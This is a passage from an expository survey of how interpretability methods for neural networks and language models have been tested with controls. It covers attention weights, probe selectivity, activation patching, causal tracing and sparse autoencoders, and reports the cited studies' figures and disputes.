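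Wiegreffe and Pinter then successfully trained whole networks to imitate the original network's predictions consistently across a dataset while using different attention weights. On film reviews, one of these networks had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. The alternative weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. The earlier paper had therefore exaggerated how freely one can change the weights, but its central claim held in these tasks.

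In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights are useful in another model. They built a simple model that processes each word without its context, and forced it to use weights from another source. The table gives this model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
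| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. It performed poorly with the alternative weights on every task except anaemia.

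This shows that ordinary attention weights tend to fall on informative words, but not that the original network made its predictions because of those words. Like ROAR, which retrained image classifiers after deleting pixels, the test measures what helps a different model. The last row, for long film reviews, gives Jain and Wallace some support. The network trained to differ had an F1 score of 0.905, yet its weights were nearly useless to the simple model, so a network can evidently predict well while its attention weights fall on unhelpful words.

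Later work complicated both positions. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that training a network to copy another's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention weights and so makes alternatives look rarer than they are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce different weights for question answering or for inference between sentences. How freely the weights can vary therefore seems to depend on the task.

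Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought the existence of alternative weights should give pause to anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. That conclusion is reasonable for BiLSTMs, but attention is harder to interpret in the transformers that replaced them and now underlie large language models. Every layer of a transformer has many sets of attention weights and mixes information between words before passing it on.

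Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, followed this mixing through transformers and found that by the middle layers, the hidden state at a word's position had lost much of its resemblance to the word it started from. When they shuffled the vectors that represent the words, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured, much as some saliency maps still showed the object after the weights were randomized. They judged the attention maps by eye and reported no measure of their similarity.

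Some current studies use attention more cautiously. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes produce a word they have been told to avoid. The words "Do not" received an average attention weight of 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed, so the failures did not coincide with lower average attention to those words. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal, which is not evidence that the model used the information.

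### Can the probe do the work itself?

Around 2018, probes (small classifiers trained on a network's activations) succeeded at so many linguistic tasks that language models appeared to have learned a great deal of grammar. But a probe also learns from its own training examples, so its success may be weak evidence of what the language model has learned.

One control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that a probe identified parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network as from a trained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly reports that a simple probe on the activations of a randomly initialised BERT predicted, with better than chance accuracy, whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Random weights scramble a sentence but do not necessarily erase which words it contains, so a probe can still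 learn that "the" is a determiner or that "awful" indicates a bad review.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label. "Cat" might get label 17 and "meows" label 4, and each word keeps its label wherever it appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the only way to learn them is to recognise each word and memorise its label. The probe's selectivity is

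selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 part-of-speech labels:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

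The three probes have almost identical accuracy on the real task. But the large one learned the meaningless labels nearly as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large probe predicted random behaviour slightly more accurately (93.0%) than real grammar (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, usually didn't help, but making the hidden layer much smaller did, with almost no loss of accuracy.

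Selectivity can also change the comparison with an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's vectors for single words through a network with random weights. A linear probe reached 96.3% on parts of speech with this untrained network and 96.6% with ELMo's second layer. On random labels, it scored about 76% with the untrained network and 65% with the second layer. Since the probe did just as well on parts of speech with the second layer, where words were harder to recognise, Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied on something ELMo had learned. The part-of-speech scores alone would not show this.

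That inference depends on the control task being a fair measure of memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task is too unlike language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal probe for the task would only memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported conflicting results. Its new probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A pretrained model may make words easy to recognise, in which case a high control score is partly due to the model and not just the probe.

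*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a replacement that accounts for how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. The more regular the relation between activations and labels, the shorter its description, and memorised labels need a long one. The paper reports that the method works without the careful tuning that selective probes require.

Control tasks are still in use, and researchers now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states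 at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat it by 0.284 on average, and those for Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.263.

Researchers can also overstate what a null control shows. Abdelhalim and colleagues tested a common method that uses a word's vector to predict properties of the word, such as what a thing looks like or what category it belongs to. They write that shuffled properties were nearly as predictable as real ones, but for one list of properties in their results, the real ones scored 0.25 and the shuffled ones 0.10, with a practical ceiling of 0.27. Part of the score comes from the structure of the dataset, but shuffling the properties removes most of the score.

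### One unit, several meanings

Researchers use probes to look for a chosen property in a model's activations. They can also start with a unit and try to work out what it represents, usually by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on the final layer of BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, those that activated it most described historical events with dates. In novels, the most activating sentences described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

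Anyone who had used only the first collection would have had a clear and convincing account of the unit. To measure how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people read each set of ten sentences without telling them how it had been chosen. Both readers found a pattern in 80% of the sets chosen for single units and in 14% of the sets drawn at random, so the patterns were mostly real properties of the sentences. But both readers also found a pattern in 82% of the sets chosen for random directions, which combine all the units in random proportions. By this measure, BERT's own units were no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them.

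Readers found these patterns partly because BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ten that lie furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. The four collections of sentences also occupy different regions, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy, so the furthest sentences in each collection have different themes. Readers may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some readers found patterns far more often than others.

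Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection of text into five groups by how strongly a unit responded, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of the pairs of a unit and a word showed such a trend. About 2% showed it in all four collections, far more than chance would produce, so the researchers did not conclude that directions in BERT are meaningless. But most of the apparent meanings were specific to one kind of text. The obvious precaution is to test an interpretation on several datasets, which takes little work and would have exposed the error about unit 221 at once.

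### Why researchers turned to intervention

Neither selectivity nor a second dataset can show that a network uses the information a researcher finds in it. In the two-pixel network, a probe could read the total brightness from a unit that had no influence on the output. The natural remedy is to intervene, because changing something the network doesn't use shouldn't affect its output.

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with realistic values, taken from the model's run on another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher stores the activations of one component, such as a layer, while the model reads the first sentence. The researcher then runs the model on the second sentence but replaces that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component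 carries information that affects the answer.

Patching can miss a component that the network normally uses, because when researchers disable one part, another sometimes takes over and the output stays the same. Two papers from 2023 showed that positive results also need careful interpretation, even when a patch changes the answer exactly as a hypothesis predicts.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

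Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined a form of patching called causal tracing. It adds noise to the name of a subject, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer knows the answer. It then restores the original activations at one place and measures how much of the answer comes back:

tracing effect = p(answer, after restoring) − p(answer, with noise)

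In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one layer raised the probability to 0.462, that would reverse half of the drop.

Earlier researchers had used causal tracing to argue that language models store facts in their early and middle layers. They then designed ROME, an editing method that changes a fact by altering the weights of one such layer. The edits worked very well, which seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. Many other studies had supported their claims about location in the same way.

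Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predict editing success, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits to a layer should work best for the facts traced to that layer. Across facts, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13 at the layer ROME normally edits and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

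Average edit success was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

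Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing reveal different things, though they do not call tracing wrong. Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing shows where an intervention can override it, which may be possible at many layers. If so, a successful edit at one layer is not evidence that the fact was stored there. They studied only short English prompts and two models, and warn that larger models may behave differently.

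### A patch that opens a new path

Researchers also patch single directions within a layer, since networks often spread a property over many units. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p be how far an activation extends along it. Patching from input A into input B changes only that part:

patched activation = activation for B + (p for A − p for B) × v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction such that patching activations along it changes the network's output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can pass this test even though the direction plays no part in the network's normal computation.

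Their simplest example takes a number x and turns it into a hidden layer of three units, (x, 0, x). It reads this layer with weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is

0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first unit varies with x, but its outgoing weight is 0. The second has a nonzero weight but always outputs 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0). The original activations are (1, 0, 1). The activations for the two inputs differ by (2, 2, 0) along this direction, so the patched activations are (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. Patching the first unit alone gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and patching the second unit alone changes nothing. The combined patch works because it uses the difference in the first unit, which the output ignores, to change the second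 unit, which is 0 for both inputs but can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. When a sentence mentions Mary and John going shopping and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model supplies "Mary". Earlier work had found that some components signal the position of the repeated name, and later components use this signal to avoid that name. A layer between them appeared to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in that layer, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A score above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

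| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% |
| One direction in the layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without its unread part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the main stream between layers | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its unread part | 127.5% |

Oddly, patching one direction has a large effect when patching the whole layer has none. Patching the whole layer inserts activations that the model produces for some sentence, whereas patching one direction creates a mixture that may never occur otherwise, just as no input to the small network produces (3, 2, 1). The layer also has many unread directions, because it has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on anything later.

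The last two rows show a valid patch, made in the main stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. The direction kept most of its effect there without the unread part, and existing knowledge of the circuit gave independent reasons to expect the signal at that point. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching a direction can work, but that a change in the output is not sufficient evidence by itself.

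They also offer an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues, showing that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change that ROME makes. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a normally inactive path, whether or not the layer had stored the fact.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, including developers of DAS, argued that the structure DAS finds in these cases is real. The small network shows why this argument is hard to dismiss. Its hidden layer can also be described by three other perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1). The activations (x, 0, x) extend along the first and second but never along the third. With output weights (0, 2, 1), the output depends on the first and third but not the second. Here (1, 1, 0) carries the signal, and the original third unit is a mixture of a direction that doesn't affect the output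 and one that is never active. In the original description these roles are reversed, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either description.

Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network, but answer that in a real model, exchanging the roles would mean mixing the activations of separate components, which is much less natural. They also find it implausible that nearly every such layer should contain a second pair of pathways that normally cancel out. The patched path certainly exists in the sense that the model's weights make it possible, but researchers still dispute whether a path that no ordinary input activates belongs in an explanation of what the model does. It may belong there if the goal is to control the model, but it is hard to see how it could if the goal is to learn how the model found "Mary".

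### Too many circuits

Patching has another difficulty even when every path is active. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers put forward as the mechanism for some behaviour, often because it can produce the behaviour with the rest switched off. Consider a network that should output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. It has four middle units:

P = 1 if at least one switch is on

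Q = 1 if both are on

R = 1 if only the first is on

S = 1 if only the second is on

The network computes P − Q + R + S and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. A researcher who keeps only P and Q gets the right answer every time and reports that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Another keeps only R and S, also gets every answer right, and reports that the network checks for each switch alone. Because the answers stay correct when either pair is removed, a third researcher might conclude that neither pair matters.

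In this example it is easy to see that the network does both, but in a large model researchers usually see only the circuit that their search returned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of toy networks by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. These searches can't establish how many rival circuits a large model contains, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that large models are prone to the same problem because they have many redundant pathways. It recommends more targeted interventions to separate the rivals. In the example, setting P to 0 while leaving Q, R and S alone would refute the claim that the network relies only on P and Q, since the output would still be correct.

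A more powerful method can also make the problem worse. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only simple maps that rotate the activations. Sutter and colleagues (2025) studied much more powerful maps and proved that researchers can use them to find arbitrary structure in a network, even a random one.

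An unrestricted map can do the computation itself, as Hewitt and Liang's large probe could. Suppose a network calculates 2 × (3 + 5) by adding 2 × 3 and 2 × 5, so it never computes 3 + 5. A researcher wants to show that it does, by changing the supposed sum from 8 to 3 and checking that the answer becomes 6. The map can read 2, 3 and 5 from the activations, add 3 and 5 itself, change the resulting 8 to 3, and write back the activations that the network would have for 2 × (1 + 2). The network then answers 6, as the researcher predicted, although it never computed the sum.

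Developers of DAS reply that a learned intervention has to work on cases outside its training examples, and that in their experience structure found in random networks fails this test. The test is a good one for simple maps, and it catches the equivalent of a probe that has memorised its labels. It is less useful against the unrestricted map in the example, which has learned to add and would pass with any new numbers. Even for simple maps, the test requires holding out some cases. A researcher who fits the map to every relevant case gets the most complete evidence that the intervention works, but has no new cases left to help distinguish real structure from spurious structure.

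## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Researchers can use probes and patching only to test for properties they have already thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find the properties itself, by rewriting a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. SAEs became very popular for interpreting large language models in 2023 and 2024. By 2026, researchers had tested them with most of the controls that earlier methods had failed.

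### More properties than units

SAEs were designed to get around units like unit 221 of BERT, which seemed to be about songs in one collection of texts and historical events in another. According to the superposition hypothesis, such units exist because a network represents more properties than it has units. The network gives each property its own direction, which causes little confusion because few properties are present at once.

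Suppose a layer has two units, and the network uses the direction (1, 0) for DNA sequences, (0, 1) for legal language and (0.6, 0.8) for Hebrew text. Both units respond to Hebrew, so neither responds to only one kind of text. The activation (3, 4) is 5 times the Hebrew direction.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

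z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a feature (many papers say "latent"), and each feature has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The function f sets most entries to zero. The dictionary is often 16 to 64 times as large as the number of units in the layer. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of all the strengths in z)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. In the example, the SAE can rebuild (3, 4) exactly from Hebrew at strength 5, or from DNA at 3 and legal language at 4. The strengths add up to 5 for Hebrew and 7 for the other two, so training favours Hebrew. Hebrew is the right feature for a Hebrew text but the wrong one for a court ruling about DNA evidence, and the loss is the same for both texts.

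Newer designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k highest-scoring features and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds have no labels, so researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly and ask for a description. A second model then uses the description to predict which other texts activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

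### The first evidence

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found features for DNA sequences and legal language, among many others. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that SAE features were easier to interpret than directions found by other methods. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's main commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when Anthropic held it at a high value, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

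Bricken and colleagues did run a null control. Their interpretability scores clearly separated the trained one-layer transformer from one with random weights, but they didn't establish whether this would hold for larger models. The Golden Gate demonstration lacked a simple baseline, such as asking the model to mention the bridge. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) point out that most later research judged SAEs by proxies such as reconstruction error. They found relatively few cases in which an SAE had helped with a practical task, and each was based on a single example and compared with baselines of varying quality.

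### Random weights and random seeds

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the weight-randomisation test of 2018 to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

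In the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the further control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result.

Random weights scramble a word's vector consistently, so an SAE can still find an easily described feature, such as one that responds to "trainers" or "papers". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different words. In trained networks, it spread across more words in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks, it stayed concentrated on one or a few words.

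Some of the descriptions also made features sound more meaningful than they were. One feature in a random network responded most strongly to "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as representing nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. They don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, because the trained networks had some features that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions. Earlier work on chess-playing networks had also found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones.

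In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to match as closely as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions.

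Two SAEs for the same layer of Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but its closest match in the other SAE had little in common with it.

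SAEs trained with the penalty on total strength, as in the loss above, shared more features with each other than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of SAEs with this older penalty had found over 90% of features shared in GPT-2. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

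*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes this look less damaging. They estimated the chance that each feature would reappear in another run, and found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features contribute little individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms.

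They also found that runs that disagree on individual features can still find the same plane. Suppose two properties occupy a plane. One run may describe it with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8). The highest cosine similarity between the two runs' directions is 0.6, so no feature counts as shared. This is a problem for researchers who want to label features one at a time, because only the plane is identifiable.

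Rewording a text can also deactivate features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, the average for rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, even though reconstruction improved. With a larger k, the scores just above and below the cutoff were more often nearly equal, so a small shift could drop a feature below the cutoff.

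Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a text's active features ranked above competing features in the paraphrase, which raised the figure for rare features by 8.83 percentage points. Perfect stability would be the wrong goal, because some rare features may represent exact wording and should change when the wording does.

### Do the features help with a task?

If SAEs find the properties a model uses, probes built on SAE features should do better than probes built on raw activations, at least when data are scarce or messy. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two answers. They compared these probes with five standard kinds of classifier trained on raw activations.

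With so many SAEs and tasks, some SAE probe was bound to win somewhere by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new data. With plenty of clean training data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding SAE probes brought no overall improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons with ordinary logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when labels were wrong and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

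A feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Its SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Its baseline used the highest value of each unit of the raw activations, a method that works poorly. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use the whole text on 60 of their tasks, the share of tasks on which these probes beat the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% once the baseline could also learn which words to use.

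Probing may be a hard test for SAEs. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even a perfect list of the model's features might offer only a small advantage over a linear classifier. But a team at Google DeepMind published similar results in March 2025. When it tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds absent from the training data, ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on SAE features. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

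### Steering, and the 2026 reply

Another way to use a feature is to set its strength while the model writes, as in the Golden Gate demonstration. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared this kind of steering with other ways of making a model write about a concept. They took 500 concepts from published SAE descriptions for each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model rated each steered text 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

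score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method that forces the bridge into every sentence therefore scores 0 if the text stops making sense.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAEs were not competitive. One method that beat them subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and uses the difference as the steering direction. This method also beat SAEs at detecting which texts contained a concept. It had the advantage of using labelled examples for each concept, whereas an SAE learns its features without labels. The examples were easy to produce, however, since a language model wrote the ones containing the concept.

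A feature could score poorly in AxBench because it was a bad feature or only because it had a bad label. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that labels and feature selection were a large part of the problem. They labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for features that were active mainly on posts with a given tag, and discarded those that scored badly on a measure of how well a feature can steer. They kept the best 50 matches from each forum and tuned the steering strength separately for each match.

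On several forums, these features steered about as well as the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but still not as well as prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen picked 100 features at random and kept their published labels, the features performed about as poorly as AxBench had reported, so the better results came from the selection and labelling.

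The reply shows that some SAE features cause text about the topic on their label. It answers AxBench less directly, because AxBench tested each method on producing concepts from a given list, while Jørgensen and Hansen took their concepts from the SAE and kept the most promising. The topics may also have been easier, since prompting improved too. But the SAE features nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept, so easier topics don't explain the whole gain.

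Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled" damage to the model and doubt its value in products. They see it mainly as a way to check labels. A label based only on the texts that activate a feature may be specific to one dataset, as with BERT's unit 221. Steering improves on this by testing what the feature causes, but Makelov and colleagues' work on patching shows that a direction can change a model's output without having that role in its ordinary computation.

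The way researchers match the strengths of two interventions can also change how they compare. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the same dictionary and features but calculated the features' strengths in two ways. They used each set of strengths in an intervention meant to switch a model's answer between "is" and "are". When they scaled the two interventions to the same size, the second failed on 11 of the 175 inputs where the first succeeded, and succeeded on one where the first failed. When they scaled them to have the same overall effect on the model's output, the two agreed on all 304 inputs.

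### Discovery

Probing and steering both start from a chosen concept, whereas SAEs were originally attractive because they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples of this. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and where it conflicted with the labels in CoLA, an established dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the labels were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. In another dataset, a punctuation feature could distinguish human text from ChatGPT's because ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

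The researchers then found that logistic regression on the raw activations led to both discoveries. The regression was less accurate than the single SAE feature on the mislabelled CoLA sentences, perhaps because a classifier using one feature can't easily fit the errors in its training labels. SAEs may also help by splitting a task into several features with separate descriptions, whereas an ordinary classifier yields one direction per task. This is a reasonable case for using SAEs to generate ideas, and it is close to the usual defence of feature visualisation. In both cases, the ideas need testing by other means.

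### Planted features and frozen dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether good scores show that an SAE has found the right features. They first made artificial activations with known features, adding up about 20 at a time from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

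The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

When all the planted features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which learns features at several levels of detail) recovered almost none, despite an explained variance of about 0.67. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

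These percentages count every feature equally, however rare. The way Korznikov and colleagues generated the data implies that the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all occurrences, and that the rarest occur about once in 300,000 examples. An SAE that misses the rarest features may therefore miss very little of the data. But rarity can't explain the results when all features were equally common. In that case, three designs rebuilt much of each activation from the wrong directions, as in the two-unit example, where a ruling on DNA evidence was identified as Hebrew.

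For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues used three null controls.

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the random weights that decide which activations a feature responds to stay fixed. Its threshold and its direction can still change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** everything learns, but the cosine similarity between a direction and its random start can't fall below 0.8.

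These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
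| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), with a small loss in reconstruction (0.79 against 0.85). But the probing figure comes from a strictly frozen control, while the other three come from the soft-frozen decoder. The strictly frozen controls were much worse at reconstruction, reaching about 0.6 against 0.85 even with JumpReLU, the better design for them.

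The soft-frozen decoder can learn a lot. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, the part perpendicular to the start has length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can turn that part in any direction perpendicular to the start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any particular target, and training a soft-frozen direction can raise this to roughly 0.6.

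Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true feature lying within reach of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but a direction can still capture much of a feature. Their further tests suggest that the learned part matters. The editing score fell from 0.728 with the limit at 0.8 to 0.712 at 0.9 and 0.681 at 0.95, and it was 0.562 when they froze the same kind of random directions completely.

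The editing test also needs a better baseline than zero. It replaces the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says Parisians speak French. The score is the average of the two success rates, so an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B scored 0.485 even though it had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance. On that model and on a second Gemma layer, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so their close agreement with the frozen SAEs there is uninformative.

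The probing result is more troubling for SAEs. The SAE with a frozen decoder is a lenient control because probes use the encoder's output, and its encoder can still learn freely. The SAE with a frozen encoder is a stricter control, and it still scored 0.638 with a single feature, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With more than 70,000 random features to choose from, one is likely to fit any given concept fairly well. Even so, the SAE with a frozen encoder kept only about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

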